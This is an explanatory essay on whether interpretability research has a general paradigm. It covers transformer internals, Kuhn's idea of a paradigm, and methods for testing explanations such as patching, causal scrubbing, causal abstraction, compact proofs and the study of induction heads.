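# Has interpretability research produced a general paradigm that explains what AI models do?

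## What would count as a general paradigm in interpretability?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the insides of neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. It is needed because engineers write the procedure by which a network learns, but not what it learns. Training produces billions of numbers with no labels, and a developer who has tested a model on a million questions may still not know how it reached any of its answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

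Researchers have proposed several general frameworks for explaining what AI models do. One is a mathematical description of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Another is the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent properties of their input as directions in a space of numbers. A third is the superposition hypothesis, that models store more of these properties than the space has dimensions. In July 2024 Daniel Tan, who works in the field, asked whether any of these is a general paradigm with high explanatory power over nontrivial phenomena, and answered that none is. Checking his answer requires definitions of "paradigm", "explanatory power" and "nontrivial", and knowing what is inside a transformer helps in defining them.

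### The parts of a transformer

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model first looks up each token of the prompt in a table to get its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that is often several thousand numbers long. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer of the network reads from and adds to.

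Each layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies each token's stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It then scores how well the current token's query matches the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing. The head rescales these scores and uses a function called softmax to turn them into positive weights that add up to one. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. If nearly all the weight falls on the preceding token, the head in effect copies something about that token into the current token's stream.

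The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. In the original transformer, the function was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in the longer list is an MLP neuron.

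Now write Aₖ for everything the attention heads of layer k add to the last token's stream, and Mₖ for what the MLP of that layer adds. For a model with n layers,

final vector = embedding + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + … + Aₙ + Mₙ

One last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Barez and colleagues trace this additive view of the network to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The view is appealing because it lets researchers ask how much each head or MLP contributed to the score of a particular word. But each term in the sum depends nonlinearly on the outputs of earlier parts. The sum also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that for any fixed input roughly changes how much each contribution counts.

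The weights are the entries of the matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values that neurons and streams take on a given input, so they change with every word. A researcher who has the model's files can print out all the weights and activations, but the printout explains nothing to the person reading it.

### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does in terms a person can follow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the goal as reverse engineering the network's computation into a full specification, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Work towards this goal relies on two concepts, the feature and the circuit.

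A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a model is said to represent internally, such as the text being in French or the current sentence containing a negation. More precise definitions differ. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not humans have a word for it. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure among the activations that predicts when a concept is present and that affects the model's behaviour when someone alters it. If a direction for "golden retriever" turned out to be the sum of independent directions for "dog" and "golden fur", it would not be a feature under the first definition but could be under the second. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of the same model and still disagree about how many features it has. Bereska and Gavves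 call the notion "central yet elusive" and read its elusiveness as a sign that the field has no paradigm yet.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. It can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLP layers or features and whose arrows show where information flows. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated phrase. Take the prompt "The brass lamp fell over, so she picked up the brass". A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's stream, so the stream at "lamp" contains the information that "brass" came before it. At the final "brass", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that information to put most of its attention weight on "lamp" and raises the score of "lamp" as the next token. Anthropic's running collection of interpretability papers,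 the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, includes one from March 2022 on the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training.

### Kuhn's account of a paradigm

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its present use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm begins as an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses in which he used the term. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a model solution that later work imitates, such as Newton's *Principia*. In the broad sense, it is everything a research community shares. The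 broad sense is the useful one for interpretability, so a paradigm here means a shared set of concepts, methods and standards within which a field poses and solves its problems.

Research without a paradigm looks like the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, as Kuhn describes it. One group of experimenters took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as basic, and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction well but attraction and repulsion poorly. Each school best explained the effects it had started from. Their theories also affected what people wrote down. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it, because this seemed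 to have nothing to do with electricity. Benjamin Franklin's theory prevailed largely because it explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, although it had no good explanation of why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

Interpretability researchers have had similar disagreements. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied networks on the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid. The field had no agreed criteria for choosing between them, and providing such criteria is a large part of a paradigm's purpose.

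Once a community has a paradigm, most of its members do what Kuhn calls normal science. They measure the facts that are important under the paradigm, improve the match between theory and observation, and extend the theory to new cases. Observations constantly violate the expectations the paradigm created. Kuhn calls these violations anomalies and says that scientists mostly live with them. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, calculations from his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth). A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory.

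Some anomalies remain unsolved and seem important enough that the best people in the field turn to them. Researchers then propose different repairs to the paradigm and stop agreeing on the rules of the field, which Kuhn calls a crisis. He says a crisis ends in one of three ways: researchers solve the problem within normal science, they leave it for a later generation with better tools, or a new candidate for paradigm appears and they fight over whether to accept it.

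In Kuhn's view, no paradigm has ever explained all the facts in its field, so a single feature that does not lie along a straight direction would not disqualify the linear representation hypothesis as a paradigm. Many exceptions central to what researchers want to explain would count against it, as would a rival hypothesis that explains them better.

### Tan's three criteria

Tan summarized Kuhn's treatment as three properties. A paradigm has good epistemics, meaning there are strong reasons to believe it, either because it fits existing data very well or because it follows from other things people accept. It is general, meaning it applies accurately to many cases that look unrelated. It is also open-ended, so others can build on it through applications or informative experiments. He then gave marks out of five.

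| Framework | Epistemics | Generality | Open-endedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical framework for transformer circuits | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition hypothesis | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Singular learning theory | 5 | 3 | 3 |

These marks are one researcher's judgements. Tan said that he wrote the piece quickly and was not an expert on parts of it. He asked readers to be especially wary of his marks for singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour.

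The mathematical framework scores well because it follows from the architecture and so holds for every transformer. The linear representation hypothesis has a problem with its definition of "feature". If a feature is whatever the model represents, the claim that models represent features as directions verges on circular. Tan thought researchers had not ruled out explanations other than superposition for why single neurons respond to unrelated things. Singular learning theory has rigorous proofs, but the experiments he knew of used only transformers with one or two layers.

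Although the mathematical framework scores 14.5 out of 15 in the table, Tan found it insufficient because it describes models at too low a level. Similarly, a complete account of an animal's chemistry would not tell us whether the animal has goals. This is a serious objection that none of his three criteria covers.

In his later work, Kuhn held that scientists choose between theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tan's criteria leave out simplicity. Epistemics roughly covers accuracy and consistency, generality corresponds to scope, and open-endedness corresponds to fruitfulness. Simplicity matters because it distinguishes an explanation from a printout of all the model's weights, which is perfectly accurate about the model on every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer several ways to measure simplicity,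 including the number of bits needed to write an explanation down, and find that interpretability methods often neglect it.

### Four tests

Tan's question also includes the word "nontrivial", and the brass lamp is a fair example of a trivial case. Anyone could have written down a procedure for it in advance: find the last place where this word occurred and repeat what came next. Researchers learned something new about transformers by discovering which heads carry out the procedure, but the behaviour itself was already easy to understand.

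A second prompt is "The currency of the country whose capital is Lima is the". The right continuation is "sol", and the prompt never mentions Peru. A model might get from Lima to Peru and then from Peru to the sol, or it might go straight from Lima to the sol because the training text paired them so often. Both routes give the same word, so the output doesn't show which one the model took, but an account of the internal computation could. The two prompts differ in degree, and a model that plans several sentences ahead or misleads its user would be much further along the same scale.

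With that added, Tan's criteria turn into four questions that one can put to any framework:

1. Does the account survive intervention?
2. Does it reach across models and tasks?
3. Does it predict results before anyone looks?
4. Does it explain behaviour that people did not already understand?

Intervention means changing something inside the model and watching what happens. If a model represents Peru as a step towards its answer, a researcher should be able to find the activations that stand for Peru, replace them with the ones for Japan, and get "yen". If the answer stays "sol", the account is wrong, or the model has another way of reaching the answer that the account leaves out. Observation alone is weaker evidence, because a researcher may be able to read "Peru" from activations that play no part in producing the answer. Researchers have developed more methods for these experiments, and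 each can mislead in its own ways.

Reach matters because a true statement about one model may be an accident. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with an example from the philosophy of science. It is a law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure, but it would be a coincidence if every member of some school board in 1964 were bald. A circuit found in one small model on one type of sentence could reflect either. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works on one model and task may not transfer to another.

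Ayonrinde and Jaburi define two measures of how well an explanation E predicts data. Its accuracy, P(x_T | E), is the probability it assigns to the data its makers fitted it to. Its fruitfulness, P(x_I | E), is the probability it assigns to data they could not see at the time. They compare these to a model's performance on its training set and on a held-out test set. As with overfitting, almost any explanation can fit known data with enough adjustment. Tan's sharpest complaint about the linear representation hypothesis raises a similar problem. Researchers credit the hypothesis when they find a straight direction but can blame the dataset or the particular model when they don't, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against it.

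The fourth question is probably the hardest to pass at present. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind a single token. Behaviours that unfold over many tokens, which include most of what people want explained, remain difficult to trace.

Together, the four questions give a working definition of explanatory power, based on how much behaviour an account covers, how exactly it does so, and whether it predicts results before researchers have seen them. A field can have a paradigm without much explanatory power. Kuhn counts Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy as a paradigm, and it organised research for centuries. Lee Sharkey has argued, in reply to those who think interpretability has no paradigm, that its researchers already share one. Even if that is right, we would still need to ask how much the paradigm explains.

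## How can one tell whether an explanation of a model is right?

Anyone who has a model's files can stop its computation at any layer, overwrite any number, let the rest run, and see what happens to the output. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. This access makes claims about a model's insides unusually easy to test, but even when an explanation passes demanding tests, competing explanations may pass them equally well.

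### Ablation and patching

Ablation means removing one component's contribution and measuring how much the model's behaviour degrades. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lists four common ways to do it: set the component's activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, add random noise to it, or replace it with its value on another input. These methods can give different results. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 8 and 12, the later layers never received a zero from it in training, so the behaviour may degrade because the zero is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost.

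Ablation can miss components that matter. If two heads both pass on "Peru", removing either one may change nothing. Later components can also compensate for the loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which they partly made up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varied from input to input. The measured drop then reflects both the head's own contribution and the rest of the model's reaction to its removal.

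Disabling a component can also suggest a role that the component doesn't have. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 microprocessor found in early home computers. They ran three video games on a simulation of the chip and disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. A little under half of the transistors made no difference to any game, and about as many stopped all three. Some stopped only one game, and a lesion study would normally label those that stopped only Donkey Kong as "Donkey Kong transistors". But a transistor does the same small job whatever program is running, such as helping to add two digits, and a game fails if it depends on that job. Jonas and Kording had noiseless data on every transistor, so better measurements would not have prevented the misleading result.

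Patching gives more specific evidence, because it swaps in a particular piece of information. Take the prompt "The currency of the country whose capital is Lima is the" and the same prompt with "Tokyo" in place of "Lima". A researcher runs the Lima prompt and saves every activation. She then runs the Tokyo prompt, but overwrites the output of one head with the saved value from the Lima run. If the head carries information about the country, the answer should move from "yen" towards "sol". With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

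| Run | Score of "sol" minus score of "yen" | Share of the effect recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima prompt | 5 | 100% |
| Tokyo prompt | −3 | 0% |
| Tokyo prompt, head A patched | 3 | 75% |
| Tokyo prompt, head B patched | 1 | 50% |

The last column comes from the formula

share recovered = (patched − Tokyo) / (Lima − Tokyo)

which for head A gives (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 75%. The two heads add up to 125%. This is possible because they may carry the same information, and because later layers respond nonlinearly. A high share can also be empty. Patching the stream at "Tokyo" before the first layer recovers 100%, but that is the same as typing "Lima". *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to such tests, warns that the score depends on the choice of prompts, and that without a comparison against random components it does not show that the chosen ones are special.

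### Causal scrubbing

Patching can show that a head matters without showing what information it passes on. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that tests a hypothesis about the information at every point in the model. Redwood Research introduced the method in a series of posts, *Causal Scrubbing*. The central idea is that any hypothesis about a mechanism implies a list of activations that one can swap without changing the behaviour. The researcher makes all those swaps at once and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

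Suppose an induction head completes "The brass lamp fell over, so she picked up the brass" with "lamp". One hypothesis is that its key at "lamp" carries only the fact that the previous word was "brass", and its value carries only the word "lamp". To test this, one can replace the key with the one at "handle" in "He polished the brass handle", the value with the one at "lamp" in "She lit the oil lamp", and everything that plays no part in the hypothesis with activations from a random text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still predict "lamp".

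The score is the percentage of the loss recovered, where loss measures how badly a model predicts. A hypothesis scores 100% if the scrubbed model predicts as well as the intact one, and 0% if it does no better than a baseline whose predictions are unrelated to the text. Redwood tested the textbook explanation of induction in a two-layer attention-only model. Although induction heads are the best-understood mechanism in language models, the explanation scored only 35%, according to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of reading notes on the work. The researchers then revised it, partly by letting the head match three consecutive tokens rather than one, and the score rose to 86%.

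In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis that every part of the model matters for everything allows no swaps, so it scores 100% even though it explains nothing. A fair comparison between hypotheses must therefore also penalise those under which more of the model is relevant.

### Causal abstraction

In a causal abstraction analysis, the researcher writes down an algorithm and then tests whether the network carries it out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task where the input is two pairs of objects and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer for (0, 0, 1, 1) is yes, since both pairs match. It is also yes for (0, 1, 1, 0), since neither does, and no for (0, 0, 0, 1). The natural algorithm has three steps:

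1. Set B₁ to true if the first pair matches.
2. Set B₂ to true if the second pair matches.
3. Answer yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

A small hand-built network can do the same task. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which add up to p = |x₁ − x₂|. Two more do the same for the second pair and add up to q. The output is

ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

which is 0 for yes and 0.01 for no. Nothing in this formula looks like B₁ or B₂, but one can test for them. Give the network (0, 0, 0, 1), for which the answer is no. Then overwrite the first pair's two neurons with their values from a run on (0, 1, 0, 0). Now p and q are both 1 and the output becomes 0, meaning yes. In the algorithm, the matching change is to switch B₁ from true to false. B₂ is already false, so the algorithm's answer also becomes yes.

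This kind of swap is an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps on which network and algorithm give the same answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. The general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on the network. The function ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's variables. In words, one should get the same result by intervening on the network and then translating as by translating and then intervening on the algorithm.

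This condition ties each experiment to a prediction from a complete algorithm, whereas a plain patching experiment can be run without any hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues show that ablation, patching and causal scrubbing are special cases of the condition. But *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that an abstraction claim is only as strong as the set of interventions it covers. Agreement between the predictions and the experiments also doesn't establish where in the network each variable sits, so *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) requires an explicit alignment that gives each variable its own block of the network.

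Trained networks rarely store a variable like B₁ in its own neurons, so Geiger and colleagues train a rotation of a layer's activations to find new axes that isolate the variable. With this method, distributed alignment search, they found the algorithm above in a network that had learned the task from examples. The researcher still has to think of the right algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since someone who tests the wrong hypotheses may miss structure that is there.

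### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Researchers usually talk as if a behaviour had one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

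The team found 85 different circuits inside this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons did. Starting instead from just two candidate algorithms, the team found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

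XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong. A language model faces far more varied demands, which may rule out more explanations. The team did find fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, though only up to four gates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

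The rotation in distributed alignment search is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if one allows any reversible map, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, that at each layer every possible output has some activation that would produce it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

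If every prompt produces a distinct activation vector, a complicated enough map can identify the prompt from the vector, compute any variable in the algorithm, and give that variable its own coordinate. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences like "Ana and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Ana". Using a nonlinear map, they matched a simple algorithm for this task to the models with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. An untrained model has no method for the task, so the perfect score can't be evidence that it used the algorithm.

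One way to make an explanation more informative is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose over training roughly in step with the model's ability. But this restriction assumes that models store information linearly, which is one of the main claims interpretability researchers want to test. The other way is to require the explanation to predict new cases. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map failed when they tested it on names absent from its training data.

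Geiger and colleagues rely on the same point in their reply. They accept that a network may, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, but say that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new circumstances. For example, someone who has found how a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers should be able to predict its answers when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. I think this is the better remedy because it makes no assumption about how models store information. Comparing every score with that of an untrained copy of the network would also catch the worst cases.

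Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that even a linear map can mislead. In a simple example, a layer has two coordinates, a and b. On real prompts a is 1 for Peru and −1 for Japan, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use b, and the model would answer "sol" if b were 1, but on real prompts b is always 0. A researcher takes the Japan activation, (−1, 0), and replaces only its component along the diagonal between the two axes with that of the Peru activation, (1, 0). This adds (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 1) and the model answers "sol". The patch appears to succeed, even though the model never uses b to represent the country. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in a small language model.

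Defenders of distributed alignment search replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the model, and Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is about what explanations are for. The reply is adequate for someone who only wants to steer the model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does without intervention. In this example, that person could catch the error by checking whether (0, 1) ever occurs on a real prompt.

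### Compact proofs

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed measuring how well people understand a model by what they can prove about it. The proof establishes a lower bound on the model's accuracy, such as that it answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly. Running the model on every input proves this without any understanding of the model, but the proof is extremely long. Someone who knows how the model works can write a shorter proof that skips most of the cases.

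"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. With lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The explanation of the model is that its attention head puts most of its weight on the largest number and copies it to the output. To use this explanation in a proof of the model's accuracy, one checks that larger numbers get enough extra attention and that the copying works for each number. This takes far fewer steps than running the model on every list.

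A proof's length and its bound both help one judge the explanation behind it. An explanation that says everything in the model matters yields only the longest proof, which closes the loophole in causal scrubbing. A false explanation gives a weak bound, because the steps that rely on it fail. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

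Noise limits how well this method works. A trained matrix consists of the pattern in the explanation plus many small leftovers with no pattern. In practice the leftovers mostly cancel out, but checking each one would make the proof too long, so a short proof has to treat them all as pushing towards the wrong answer. These worst cases compound from one component to the next, until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues identified this compounding as the main obstacle, and it should get worse with every layer.

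### Standards for a good explanation

Some philosophical work proposes criteria for comparing explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, one program might add by carrying digits and another by looking up every sum in a table. Because their outputs are identical, an account of the first is behaviourally faithful to the second, but it is not explanatorily faithful. They also treat understanding as a form of compression, with the caveat that a shorter description, such as a zip file, is not always easier to understand.

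Their earlier *Evaluating Explanations* collects the virtues that several philosophical traditions look for in an explanation, and finds compact proofs promising because they take many of these virtues into account. Rival explanations remain a problem, since one may be simpler and another more accurate. A researcher also needs a map between an algorithm's steps and a model's activations to compare them, which brings back the problem that Sutter and colleagues found.

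Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue for explanations of how a whole system is organised, because explanations of single decisions don't show how it will behave in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. People could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image doesn't explain why it had more influence than the apple. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict. This is a good argument for studying how whole systems are organised, but it doesn't provide a way to decide between two competing explanations of the same system.

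Two papers from 2026 try to be more formal. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure an explanation in bits:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour

One method measures an explanation's complexity and its unfaithfulness to the model, then selects the least complex explanation whose errors stay below a chosen limit. The limit applies to each component separately, so an explanation can't pass by getting only the final output right. Complexity is hard to measure because the length of an explanation for a human depends on what that person already knows. The method instead uses a quantity that a computer can calculate from the model's structure.

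Hu and colleagues offer a procedure instead of a score. Researchers first treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They then establish whether the model uses the information they found, what each component does, how the components work together, and what stays the same in other models and conditions. A study that followed the whole procedure would be much stronger than a typical patching study, but two teams could follow it and still disagree.

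None of these proposals is in general use. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still lacks a general logic for inferring mechanisms from experimental results. Individual studies have their own criteria. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, for example, builds on three that an earlier team used for a single circuit: the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, contain no unnecessary parts, and leave out nothing relevant. Even the first criterion means different things in different papers, because patching results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and what they measure. A circuit that recovers 90% of an effect in one study may therefore be a worse explanation than one that recovers 70% in another.

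## What does the mathematical framework for transformer circuits explain?

Elhage and colleagues started with transformers small enough to write out as exact formulas. They removed the MLPs, ignored layer normalisation and added attention layers one at a time. The formula for each stage separates operations that the usual description of a transformer combines.

### Models with no layers and with one layer

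A model with no layers turns the current token's embedding directly into scores for the next token, called logits:

logits = W_U W_E t

Here t is a column of about 50,000 entries, all zero except for a single 1 that marks the current token. The embedding matrix W_E turns t into the start of the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The product W_U W_E is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. Since the model has no access to earlier tokens, the best it can do is learn how likely each token is to follow the current one (bigram statistics).

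Now add one layer of attention heads. At position i, head h gives each position j up to i an attention weight Aʰᵢⱼ, and adds information from those positions to the stream. The logits become

logitsᵢ = W_U (W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ)

The h is a label and not a power. Wʰ_OV is the product of the head's value matrix and its output matrix. Multiplying out the bracket gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U Wʰ_OV W_E) tⱼ

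Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because it turns a stack of layers into a sum of routes from input to output. The first term is the direct path, the same product of matrices as in the model with no layers. In larger models, this path often covers word pairs that grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack" and "Obama". Each remaining term belongs to one head.

The attention weights have a formula of their own:

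Aʰᵢⱼ = softmax over j of tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ Wʰ_QK W_E) tⱼ

Wʰ_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and the raised T swaps the rows and columns of a matrix or vector so that the whole product is a single number. The bracketed matrix here is the head's QK circuit, whose entries show how strongly one token attends to another. The bracketed matrix in the previous formula is the OV circuit, whose entries show how attending to a token affects the logit of every possible next token.

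Because a head has only these two tables, it makes a particular kind of mistake. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK circuit must make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely when the head attends to "keep". The head then also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of trained one-layer models, but they did not measure how much the errors worsened the models' predictions. This is a small case of the framework explaining behaviour that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone.

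### How two layers make an induction head

In a two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. That output changes where the later head attends if it enters the query or key, and what information the head moves if it enters the value. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. The induction head depends on K-composition.

Take the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for any token. The induction head should continue it with B, just as it continued the second "brass" with "lamp". In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies what it finds into the current stream. The streams then contain this information:

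| Position | Current token | Preceding token | Does the key match a query for A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

In layer 2, the induction head at position 4 computes its query from the current token, A. It computes its keys from the part of each position's residual stream that describes the preceding token, so the query matches only position 2, where the preceding token is A. The head puts most of its attention weight on position 2. The value at position 2 comes from that position's own token, B, so the head raises the logit of B. If A had not occurred before, the head would attend to the first token of the text and add almost nothing.

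The algebra shows what the weights must look like for this to work. After layer 1, the stream at position j is roughly

xⱼ = W_E tⱼ + W_OV(prev) W_E tⱼ₋₁

where "prev" marks the previous-token head. The induction head's attention score is xᵢᵀ W_QK(ind) xⱼ. Multiplied out, it has four terms, and the important one is

tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) W_E) tⱼ₋₁

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before position j. If its diagonal entries are large, the score is high when the two tokens match. A standard one-layer model cannot make this comparison in general, because its key at B contains no information about the token before B.

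Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of language was no help. The heads attended to the predicted positions. The weights also had the structure the theory requires, with a QK term that matched tokens with themselves and an OV circuit that copied tokens.

However, a software bug had hidden part of the mechanism. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also used an earlier head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits Redwood's causal scrubbing test, in which the textbook explanation did much better once it allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens. The basic account described the flow of information correctly but oversimplified what the head matches.

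### The case for induction heads as the source of in-context learning

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. Literal copying could not explain that much, so they suggested that when the current token resembles an earlier token A, some heads promote something that resembles B, the token that followed A.

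Researchers defined induction heads by what the heads do on repeated random tokens, because they could not trace the weights in models with MLPs. This definition covers more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they saw evidence of induction heads that find the position of the earlier occurrence of the current token and then shift attention one place forward, without needing a key that describes the preceding token.

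"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose suddenly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve has a bump there. One-layer models had no such change and formed no induction heads.

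The models' errors changed too. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". One would expect an induction head to make this mistake, since "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

A better test changed the architecture. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at one position with the key just before it:

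new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for every head. The key at B can include information about A without an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with mixed keys should show it too and deeper models might show it earlier, and both happened.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning they measured came from induction heads. They had no such experiments for their full-scale models. They graded their own evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as follows:

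| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Mixed keys shift both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Some heads match abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility |
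| The known mechanism should help | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
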